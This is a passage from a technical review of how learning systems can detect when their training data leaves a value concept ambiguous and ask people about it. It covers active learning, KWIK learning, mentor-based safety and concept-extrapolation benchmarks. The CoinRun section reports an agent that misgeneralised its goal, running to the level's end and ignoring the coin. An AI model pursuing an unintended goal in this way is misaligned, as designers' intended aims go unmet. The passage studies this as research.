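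However, the learner must already know that the person values happiness and regards smiles as its effect. It can't tell from the labels on the four scenes alone whether people value smiles for their own sake. The proposal hasn't been tested in an experiment, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that depend on false beliefs. For example, it is not obvious whether the system should help someone who wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

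### When people have no settled answer

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. This definition covers outcomes the person has never thought about, but it assumes there is a single way they would judge each one.

In a well-known example from legal theory, a park bans vehicles, and someone proposes to install a truck there as a memorial. The wording of the ban covers the truck, but its purpose may not, since a memorial truck does not pose the same risk as traffic. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) traces the rule to a 1958 debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. For ordinary cars, the wording and the purpose give the same answer, so the people who made the rule may never have had to choose between them. If a system asks them about the truck, they may be deciding on the spot.

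A single person can also judge an action in several ways. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, note that people may ask whether an action causes harm or whether it breaks a rule. They found evidence that adults and children also use universalization in new situations, asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. These methods can agree on familiar cases and disagree on a new one.

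Experience can change which method people use to make moral decisions. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule and cost-benefit reasoning favored different choices. In each of four experiments, 50% to 55% of participants chose the cost-benefit option on the first dilemma. Their later choices changed more when cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes than when following rules did.

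A system trained on the pooled answers to that first dilemma would learn that people split about evenly, and more labels would only make that estimate more precise. But the split could mean that everyone was torn, or that half the people were sure of one answer and half were sure of the other, in which case the average would describe neither group.

People treat disagreement as evidence about what kind of claim is in dispute. A child in Australia may learn that July is a winter month, then hear film characters call it a summer month and infer that the answer depends on the hemisphere. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people similarly use consensus to infer whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to some standard. A learning system could likewise keep two conflicting sets of labels apart instead of treating one as error.

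### Is the concept unsettled, or were the examples poor?

Asking the same people about the same kind of case several times could help separate these possibilities. Suppose the learner's hypotheses disagree on a case, such as the smiling puppet, and ten people each judge four versions of it on different days. The versions should differ so that people don't just repeat a remembered answer, but only in details that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Each version should also state the important facts, such as whether the figure is a machine, so that people don't interpret the case differently.

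Even people with firm views sometimes slip. If slips are independent, the 88% agreement between repeated answers in Marti, Wu and colleagues' study implies that a person gives their usual answer about 93.6% of the time. The chance of giving the same answer four times out of four is then 0.936^4, or about 77%. For someone who in effect flipped a coin each time, it would be 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%. The table shows roughly what to expect.

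| Total answers out of 40 | People who give the same answer all four times | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 37 to 3 | About 8 of 10 | People share a settled concept, and the earlier examples did not cover this case |
| About 20 to 20 | About 8 of 10 | The labels mix at least two concepts |
| About 20 to 20 | About 1 of 10 | People have not settled the case |

The totals alone can't distinguish the last two rows, so the system needs to know who gave each answer. Real results would often fall in between, because some people may have made up their minds and others not. Ten people are also too few to reveal a concept that only a small minority holds.

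Consistent answers can still change later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a father with homophobic views who learns that his own child is gay. By his principles, he should value the child less than he does, and he may resolve the conflict by changing those principles. In their simulations, when a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen person, impartial principles became dominant after three generations. When people mostly formed attachments within their own group, the change took about ten generations.

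May thinks that such conflicts help explain why American attitudes toward gay people changed so quickly across age groups. Before he learned about his child, the father would probably have given the same answer all four times. Asking people again after they have considered related cases and opposing arguments would reveal some of these changes, but not those caused by experiences they have not yet had.

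## How can a learner measure ambiguity, and what does asking guarantee?

Asking ten people about a smiling puppet helps only if the learner has already picked out the puppet as a case worth asking about. It can do this by measuring how much its hypotheses disagree. In the four-scene example, the learner that assumes weak sampling gives a probability of 0.45 to "looks happy", 0.45 to "looks happy and has a mind" and 0.10 to "looks happy and no wind".

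### Three measures of uncertainty

*Entropy* expresses uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*_*i* log₂ *p*_*i*,

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

The learner can compute the entropy over its hypotheses, which here is 1.37 bits. This measures uncertainty about the whole concept, so it does not help the learner choose which case to ask about. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 4,096 consistent hypotheses has 12 bits of uncertainty about the concept, but exactly 1 bit about each unseen scene.

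The entropy of the prediction for a single case is more useful. A smiling puppet in still air has a 0.55 chance of counting as good, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. A happy person in wind has a 0.90 chance, which gives 0.47 bits. The learner should therefore ask about the puppet first.

**Expected information gain**, the measure that psychologists used to score people's Battleship questions, subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the concept:

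gain(*x*) = *H*(label of *x*) − Σ *p*(*h*) *H*(label of *x* if *h* is true).

If people never make mistakes and the concept has sharp boundaries, each hypothesis determines every label. The subtracted term is then zero, so the gain equals the entropy of the prediction. The two measures differ when labels are partly random. Suppose half of labelers would say a person with half a smile looks happy. Then, in still air, all three hypotheses give this person a 50% chance of being labeled "good".

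| Case | Chance of the label "good" | Entropy of the prediction (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person, no wind | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy person, wind | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Smiling puppet, no wind | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Smiling puppet, wind | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Person with half a smile, no wind | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

A learner that chooses questions by the entropy of its predictions would ask about the half-smile first and could keep asking forever, because no answer favors any of its hypotheses over the others. A learner that uses expected information gain would skip the half-smile and ask about the puppets.

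Ordinary labeling mistakes have a similar effect. If people give the wrong label 10% of the time, the label of a happy person in still air has an entropy of 0.47 bits, even though every hypothesis predicts the same label for that person. The gain from asking falls to 0.53 bits for the puppet in still air and 0.21 bits for the happy person in wind.

The preference for asking about minds still comes from the prior. If the three hypotheses each had a probability of one-third, asking about either the puppet in still air or the happy person in wind would gain 0.92 bits. The three measures also leave out how bad it would be to get a case wrong.

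### Asking wherever hypotheses disagree

A learner can also choose questions without using probabilities. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels and asks about a case only if two of those hypotheses disagree on it. David Cohn and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind, now called CAL, in 1994. In the example, CAL would ask about puppets and wind but never about weeping people.

Checking every hypothesis is impractical when there are many. In *query by committee*, a method from the early 1990s, the learner draws a few plausible hypotheses at random and asks for a label when they disagree. If the learner draws four from its posterior, they disagree about the puppet in still air 87% of the time and about the happy person in wind 34% of the time.

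The number of labels such a learner needs depends partly on the *disagreement coefficient*, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) describes as a measure of how much of the space is still ambiguous. For each *r*, the definition considers all the hypotheses that differ from the true concept on at most a share *r* of cases. It divides the share of cases on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree by *r*. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all *r* above the learner's target error rate.

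Suppose "looks happy" is the true concept, 1% of cases are smiling puppets in still air, 5% are happy people in wind, and no puppets appear in wind. At *r* = 1%, the only rival is the hypothesis about minds, and the ratio is 1. At *r* = 5%, both rivals qualify and the hypotheses disagree on 6% of cases, so the ratio is 1.2. A coefficient this low means the doubtful region shrinks about as fast as the hypotheses improve.

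The other extreme is a set of 1,000 concepts, each of which includes a different one of 1,000 equally common cases and nothing else. Any two of them differ on only 0.2% of cases, but no case gets the same label from all of them, so the coefficient is 500. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) showed that with concepts of this kind, even a learner that chooses its own questions may have to ask about all but one of the cases, because each "no" rules out only one concept.

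These methods usually guarantee a low *average* error on cases like those in training. The University of Washington's *Binary Classification* lecture notes give a standard bound. If a hypothesis from a list of *N* fits ln(*N*/δ)/ε random labeled cases, it has an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With three hypotheses, 410 cases give 95% confidence that the chosen one is right at least 99% of the time. But if puppets make up 1% of cases, a concept that is wrong about every puppet can still be right 99% of the time. The guarantee also stops applying if the system starts building puppets, because they would no longer be 1% of the cases it encounters.

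The learner also needs a case to ask about. Many active learners choose from a pool of unlabeled cases, while others make up their own. Sharma compared the two approaches for concepts defined by a weighted sum of features, where a case belongs if the sum is positive. For a learner that makes up cases, the number of labels needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error rate. A large enough pool can nearly match this if it covers every direction in the space of features and does not concentrate on certain boundaries. But in three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, there are distributions of cases for which the number of labels grows with 1/ε. Cutting the error rate to a thousandth would then take about a thousand times as many labels.

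Made-up cases can be unrealistic or uninformative. Angluin noted that a system might struggle to produce a realistic X-ray with the features it needs to ask about. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that the learner may ask "weird" questions that provide little information, and suggests sampling from a realistic model of possible questions instead.

### Learning without guessing

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a stricter standard, usually called *KWIK* after the paper's title. They describe learning as a game. The learner receives a list of hypotheses, and an opponent secretly picks one as the true concept. The opponent then presents cases one at a time, in whatever order is hardest for the learner. For each case, the learner must either predict the label or answer "I don't know". It sees the label only after answering "I don't know", and a single wrong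 prediction loses the game. To win, it must also keep the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit. (If the labels are numbers or noisy, predictions need only be within ε of the truth, and the learner may lose with a small probability δ.)

The *enumeration algorithm* wins this game for any finite list of hypotheses if the labels contain no noise. It keeps all the hypotheses that fit the labels so far. If they all agree on the label for a new case, it predicts that label. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", sees the label and removes every hypothesis that predicted a different one. The table shows one run on the three concepts, with "looks happy" as the true one.

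| New case | Hypotheses left | Learner's answer | Label it then sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeping person, no wind | All three | "Not good" | None |
| Smiling puppet, no wind | All three | "I don't know" | Good |
| Happy person, wind | "Looks happy", "looks happy and no wind" | "I don't know" | Good |
| Smiling puppet, wind | "Looks happy" | "Good" | None |

If the person had called the first puppet "not good", only "looks happy and has a mind" would have remained, and the learner would never have asked again.

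With *N* hypotheses, the algorithm can answer "I don't know" at most *N* − 1 times. It gives this answer only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the label that follows eliminates at least one of them. No label eliminates the true concept, so at most *N* − 1 hypotheses can be eliminated. This argument doesn't depend on how common the cases are, so it would still hold if the system's own actions changed which cases it encountered.

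The bound is useful only if the list of hypotheses is short. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses about who plays which role, so the bar's owner needs at most 379 answers. In the four-scene example with all 4,096 hypotheses, the learner would ask about each of the 12 unseen scenes.

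Refusing to guess can also mean asking a very large number of questions. Many value concepts probably require several features at once, such as "looks happy, has a mind and is free". A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "not good" whenever it is unsure about a case. Each time it is wrong, it learns that none of the features the case lacked were necessary, so with *n* features it makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner has to ask instead, and an answer of "not good" reveals only that at least one of the missing features is necessary. Li and colleagues note that it may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) answers, or about a million for 40 features.

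Concepts based on weighted sums are much easier. In another of their examples, a traveler learns the cost of roads, each described by three numbers. The true weights, which the traveler doesn't know, are 1, 2 and 0. After one trip by the middle route, the traveler knows that a road described as (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and that a road described as (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these costs perfectly and make the middle route look cheapest, at 13. A traveler who settles on these weights will keep taking the middle route and never discover that the top route costs 12.

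A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. A road described as (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between those of the two known roads. The cost of (0, 0, 1) could be anything, so the learner asks for it. With *d* features and no noise, it needs at most *d* answers.

A learner needs more answers when people disagree about a case, because it may have to estimate what share of them would call it good. By Li and colleagues' formula, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), it needs 185 answers about a single case to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 18,445 to estimate it to within 1 point.

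### Trading questions for mistakes

KWIK in effect treats an error as infinitely worse than a question, as *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out. Allowing even one mistake can save many questions. With 10,000 hypotheses, a KWIK learner may need 9,999 answers. Another learner predicts the majority answer when fewer than 100 hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise asks. Each question then removes at least 100 hypotheses, so the learner needs at most 99 questions before it can always predict. If it makes its one mistake and learns of it, fewer than 100 hypotheses remain, and it can finish by the KWIK rules with at most 98 more questions, for a total under 200.

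Such savings have limits. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies learners that may abstain while an adversary controls some of the cases they see. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force on the order of *T*^α errors or *T*^(1−α) abstentions over *T* cases. With a million cases and α = ½, both figures are about a thousand, ignoring constants.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses a further measure of ambiguity to manage this trade-off when the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases. Let ρ_*k* be the probability that the remaining hypotheses could label *k* random cases in every possible way. The measure is

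Θ = Σ β^*k* ρ_*k*,

where the sum starts at *k* = 0 and β sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. The learner abstains only if both labels, "good" and "not good", would each leave more than three-quarters of Θ. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more.

With the three concepts and the shares of puppets and wind given above, Θ is 1 + 0.06β. For the smiling puppet, the label "good" would leave Θ at 1 + 0.05β, and "not good" would leave it at 1. If β is 1, the learner abstains. If β is 10, it predicts "good", because a mistake would reduce the ambiguity more than a mistaken prediction of "not good" would. This may be a sensible way to limit the number of errors, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to build puppets.

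### If the true concept is not on the list

All these versions of KWIK learning assume *realizability*, meaning that the true concept is among the hypotheses. Suppose a good scene actually requires a happy look, a mind and still air, and that this combination is not one of the three candidates. The learner asks about the puppet, is told "not good" and keeps only "looks happy and has a mind". It then fails by wrongly calling a happy person in wind "good" without asking.

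Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed this assumption by letting the best hypothesis on the list be only approximately right. They found that learning can be much slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed to learn a weighted sum may then grow exponentially with the number of features, *d*, whereas *d* labels are enough when the labels are noise-free and some hypothesis on the list is exactly right.

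Taylor explored another approach in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The learner has a prior *Q* over all the ways of labeling cases, while the true concept comes from an unknown distribution *P*. The *grain of truth* condition requires that

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every labeling *f*.

*Q* may be wrong, but it must give every possibility at least 1/*k* of its true probability. Suppose *P* gives 0.90 to "looks happy and has a mind" and 0.05 to each of the other two concepts. The learner's prior of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 satisfies the condition with *k* = 2.

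Under this condition, the true probability that a plan leads to disaster is at most *k* times the learner's estimate before it sees any labels. This follows from adding up the inequality over all the labelings on which the plan would lead to disaster. If *k* is 1,000, a learner that wants to keep the true risk below one in a thousand has to keep its estimate below one in a million, so it would ask many more questions than a learner that trusted its prior. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a learner could perform well and avoid catastrophe under this condition in some settings. But if *Q* gives the true concept zero probability, no value of *k* is large enough. Designers also have no obvious way to find out what *k* is.

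*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, needs neither a prior nor a list of hypotheses. For each new case, it tries every possible label and checks how unusual the case would look with that label compared with earlier labeled cases. It discards a label only if the case would then rank among, say, the most unusual 5%. The set of remaining labels contains the true one about 95% of the time, and a set that contains both "good" and "not good" signals ambiguity.

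Taylor and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough. First, the 95% figure assumes exchangeability, roughly that the order of the cases carries no information, and this assumption fails if the system's actions change what it sees later. Second, 95% is too low when a single error could be very serious, since about 50 of every 1,000 sets would leave out the true label. Raising the figure to 99% does not solve this, because the errors could all fall on one rare kind of case. If 1% of cases are puppets, the method could be wrong about every puppet and still be right 99% of the time.

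### Seeing only one right answer

Some training data contain less information than a full label. A demonstration of how to handle a request, for example, shows one acceptable response but not which others would also have been acceptable. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, proved that an otherwise easy concept can be impossible to learn from such data.

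In one of their examples, every request has three possible responses. Either the first response is always acceptable, along with the second or the third depending on the request, or the second and third are always acceptable and the first never is. A learner that sees all the acceptable responses to just one request can tell which case it is in, and from then on can always give the first response in the former case or the second in the latter.

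But a demonstrator may never show the first response. The learner then sees only the second and third, which fits both possibilities. However many demonstrations it sees, it can't tell whether the first response is acceptable, and it can't be sure of the second or third for a new request. Trying the first response once and being told whether it was acceptable resolves the ambiguity.

Even when demonstrations are enough, learning from them can be inefficient. Hanneke and colleagues show that if each request has up to three acceptable responses, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten can take roughly a thousand times as many demonstrations. It takes only about ten times as many examples if each one shows the full set of acceptable responses.

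### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

The guarantees so far concern labels, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a system that acts and can't undo its mistakes. At each step, the system either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities across all steps is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The system never observes these probabilities, so it can learn about them only from the mentor.

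Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, with the added risk at most *L* times the distance between the two. Under this assumption alone, if the system asks about a shrinking share of cases, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe still approaches 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible cases into many small groups, each with its own right action, so the system learns nothing about the other groups from an answer about one. By the proof's rough estimate, with *L* = 1, a system that asks 10,000 questions over a million decisions has about a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and one that asks a million questions over a billion decisions has about a 2% chance.

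Asking guarantees more if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that a system could learn in the absence of catastrophes. The system then runs a standard learning algorithm and checks each action it proposes, asking the mentor unless the mentor has taken that action in a similar case. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the check keeps each one small. As the number of decisions grows, the total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which the system asks.

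*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to a system that must also achieve a goal. The system's average performance approaches the mentor's, even though it starts with no knowledge of its environment and is never reset. However, it may need the mentor's help for a long time. If *n* measurements describe each case, the bound on the number of questions over *T* decisions grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring constants, with four measurements the bound is 25% of a million decisions and 13% of a billion. With a hundred measurements, it is still 90% of a billion.

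Other researchers have changed the mentor's role or how the system decides to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the system do nothing instead. The system can then learn cautiously from moderately unfamiliar cases, but if every case is far from what it knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to Bayesian uncertainty, with a prior too broad for any computer to calculate exactly. When that uncertainty makes pursuing its goal risky, the system hands control to a mentor. While pursuing its goal, it will not cause any event with a short enough description unless a mentor has caused that event first. If "the world fills with smiling puppets" is such an event and no mentor has caused it, the system would avoid causing it without having to know whether the puppets are good.

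Local generalization needs no prior, but it requires a suitable measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably needs the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two cases should count as far apart. The system can work without the value of *L*, but it must detect when a case is unfamiliar. In the four-scene example, a smiling puppet in still air and a happy person in wind each differ from a labeled scene by one feature, so a distance that counts features would treat them as equally unfamiliar. If distance were measured by the pixels of a photograph, a lifelike puppet might be closer to the labeled scenes than a person on a windy hill.

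## How can a learner find the features its data leave open?

The four-scene example gives the learner its features in advance, but a system that learns from photographs gets only pixels. It has to find hypotheses worth comparing before it can measure how much they disagree.

### Training the same network again

The simplest way to look for rival concepts is to train a network several times and see where the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

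D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then compared each version's ratings for "a doctor is walking" paired with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They correlated each version's gender associations with the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so the training data left open how much the model should rely on gender.

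A simulated epidemic shows how this can happen even when the model is exactly right. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and *D* separately. Both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 give a rate of 0.2 a day. Yet the first pair implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%.

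Disagreement between copies shows that the data left something open, but copies can also agree on something the data left open. D'Amour and colleagues call their test conservative for this reason. The copies share an architecture and a bias toward simple rules. If that bias favors "looks happy" over "looks happy and has a mind", 50 copies may all label a smiling puppet good.

### Training predictors to disagree

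Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) made disagreement part of the training in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method, DivDis, starts from labeled examples that two features explain equally well, such as pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It also needs unlabeled pictures from the conditions in which the system will work. Some of these might show cows in the desert.

DivDis trains one network with several "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. Every head has to fit the labels, but on the unlabeled pictures the heads' predictions should be statistically independent of one another. The training procedure minimizes

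Σ fit(*f*_*i*) + λ₁ Σ *MI*(*f*_*i*, *f*_*j*) + λ₂ Σ reg(*f*_*i*).

Here fit(*f*_*i*) is the error of head *i* on the labeled examples, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two terms count. The middle term adds up the *mutual information* between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

*MI*(*f*_*i*, *f*_*j*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

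where *a* and *b* run over the answers the two heads can give. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that a head can't satisfy the objective by calling every unlabeled picture a cow.

Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between the heads' answers rather than simply rewarding disagreement. If disagreement were rewarded, a second head could always give the opposite answer to the first on the unlabeled pictures while still relying on the same feature. The mutual information penalty rules this out, because each head's answer would completely determine the other's.

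After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads differ on them. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads. A person can instead choose a head without labeling anything new, by looking at a map of the image regions that each head relies on.

In one test, every waterbird in the labeled photographs appeared over water and every landbird over land. Each method's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%. Two independently trained networks, with the same procedure for choosing between them, scored 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 such labels to retrain all or part of a network.

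On a benchmark of celebrity faces, DivDis reached 55% accuracy on the worst group, while a rival method reached 81% when researchers could tune it using labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, the rival method fell to 41% and DivDis stayed at 55%. Designers who don't know which feature is misleading don't have those labels.

### What the unlabeled data can reveal

DivDis treats two concepts as the same if they give the same answer for every unlabeled case. In the four-scene example, "looks happy" and "looks happy and has a mind" differ only on smiling puppets. If the unlabeled set contains none, DivDis's training does not push the heads to separate the two concepts. If the set contains happy people on windy hills, the heads may differ over wind, and the system's query will be about that instead.

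Even with puppets in the unlabeled set, the objective may not lead to the right rival. Suppose the set has equal numbers of smiling people, weeping people, smiling puppets and weeping puppets, all in still air, and the first head has learned "looks happy". The table shows the scores of three candidates for the second head that all fit the four original labels.

| The second head calls a scene good if | Share of unlabeled scenes called good | Mutual information with the first head (bits) |
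|---|---|---|
| The figure looks happy | 50% | 1.00 |
| The figure looks happy and has a mind | 25% | 0.31 |
| It shows a smiling person or a weeping puppet | 50% | 0 |

The objective favors the third candidate, which no person would propose, though a network's bias toward simple rules may counteract this. If the person in fact requires a mind, each of the two heads would be right about half of the puppets, the first about the weeping ones and the second about the smiling ones, so labels for all the puppets would not favor either head.

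Lee and colleagues mostly tested DivDis on cases in which either of two features, such as the bird or its background, could explain the label alone. But value concepts often differ because one adds a condition to the other. For these, DivDis may be better at detecting ambiguity than at finding the right concepts. The two heads in this example would disagree about every puppet, which correctly shows that puppets are ambiguous, even though neither head has the right rule.

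### Faces with words printed on them

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong approached the problem by considering how a system's picture of the world changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal to situations where this has happened. Physicists did something similar when relativity replaced Newton's theory and they had to work out what "energy" now meant. An old concept can have one clear successor or several.

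Aligned AI built a test of this ability called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on it. In the labeled images, every smiling face says "HAPPY" and every other face says "SAD". A system trained on them could be learning to recognize emotions or to read. It also gets unlabeled images, some of which are mismatched, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It has to produce two classifiers from these images, one for the expression and one for the word. A person could then show which one was meant by labeling a single mismatched image.

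The *mix rate* is the share of unlabeled images that are mismatched. DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50% because its objective penalizes mutual information between the heads. At 50%, the expression and the word are independent, so the correct pair of classifiers has zero mutual information. At 10%, the correct classifiers agree on 90% of the images and have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so the objective pushes the heads away from that correct pair.

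The benchmark scores systems at mix rates from 0% to 30%. Low rates matter because a system should notice the problem after a few odd cases. At a mix rate of 10%, Aligned AI's own method was right 92.5% of the time. The baseline is 75%, because a system that learned only to read the words would get every word right and half the expressions.

One commenter objected that HappyFaces is a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, match two of them to the labeled examples and build both classifiers from the result. Another asked what would stop contestants from cropping each image to separate the face from the word. The organizers replied that cropping would be cheating, because it relies on a person already knowing the two features. The first commenter pointed out that outside a competition, a customer would want engineers to use everything they know. The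 test is still useful for features that the engineers did not think of, and Aligned AI said it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of detecting unexpected changes after a system is in use.

Even the number of features depends on the data. In the interview, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten zero above another, labeled "zero", and similar pairs of ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero also predicts the label, as do hundreds of other fragments. The useful features are the two digits if the unlabeled images include a zero above a one, or the left and right halves if they include digits whose halves don't match.

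Armstrong also considers an AI system that learns from videos of happy and sad people. The hypothesis that only the videos matter will always fit best, because the videos are all the system has seen. Armstrong believes that a system with a good model of the world would still find the hypothesis about real people fairly easily, because it would rank far above hypotheses about unrelated things, such as the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong acknowledges that this is unproven, but if it is true, a learner could list a few plausible rival hypotheses and ask about them.

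### Can a system choose correctly without asking?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end. When the coin was in the middle, the agent usually ignored it. After training on levels with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth, the agent collected coins wherever they were. A little variation in the training data can therefore be enough to teach the intended goal, provided that designers know which feature to vary.

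Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) solved the original version of the problem in *CoinRun* with an agent called ACE, which received no reward information in the new levels. But the training rewards fit both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, equally well. They can't explain why ACE went for the coin, so that preference must have come from the method. A designer who wanted the character to reach the end of the level would have supplied the same rewards, and ACE would have made the wrong choice for that designer.

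The broader research program is unfinished. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) still lists solutions to the program's three main components as work for a future research team.

### Reading attention from variation

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also use its teacher's consistency as evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu in May 2026, uses it to find features that the teacher may have neglected. In one example, the teacher always keeps a coffee cup upright but moves it past a laptop at many different distances. The teacher may not care about the distance, or may not have been paying attention to it.

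Merker and colleagues describe a movement τ by features φ_*i*(τ), such as its distance from the laptop. The teacher's true weight for each feature is θ_*i*, and β_*i* measures how much attention the teacher pays to it. The probability of demonstrating τ is

*P*(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_*i* θ_*i* φ_*i*(τ)).

Only the product β_*i*θ_*i* affects the demonstrations. If β_*i* is zero, every value of θ_*i* predicts the same behavior, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal whether the laptop matters.

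The robot first calculates the variance of each feature, σ_*i*², across the demonstrations. To know what counts as high, it needs reference distributions. The researchers simulate teachers who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in either case. For any set *U* of features that the teacher may have neglected, Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(*U* | σ²) ∝ *P*(*U*) × Π *P*(σ_*i*² | ignored) × Π *P*(σ_*i*² | attended),

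where the first product covers the features in *U* and the second covers the rest.

Suppose a feature's variance over ten demonstrations averages 1 when teachers attend to it and 4 when they ignore it, and that both distributions have the chi-squared shape the researchers found to fit well. An observed variance of 4 then favors "ignored" by about 1,400 to 1, while a variance of 1 favors "attended" by about 18 to 1.

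The robot picks the most probable set of features and asks about it using a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The teacher then gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The robot combines the two batches, relying on the new one for the features it asked about and on the old one for the others. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so the researchers use a language model to remove features that are unlikely to matter.

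### Simulations and a test with people

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee over a table. Four features mattered: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations in which they ignored one or two of these features, then gave up to five more about whatever the robot asked.

When the teacher had ignored one feature, the method recovered the true reward better than asking about random features did, whichever feature was ignored. It did nearly as well as a robot that was told which one. Its advantage was less consistent when the teacher had ignored two features. Cup height was a special case because movements chosen for the other three features often happened to keep the cup low too. A feature can therefore be underspecified without causing bad behavior in familiar conditions.

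Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. The robot gave no guidance before some demonstrations, showed how it would currently move before others, and named the feature it was uncertain about before the rest. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned reward got worse with the other two approaches, by 0.018 and 0.016.

Most of this benefit seems to have come from the robot knowing how to interpret the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, even demonstrations given after the robot named a feature made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they assumed in every condition that people had attended to the right feature, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But that assumption is justified only if the robot has named the feature, because people who had just watched the robot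 move often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

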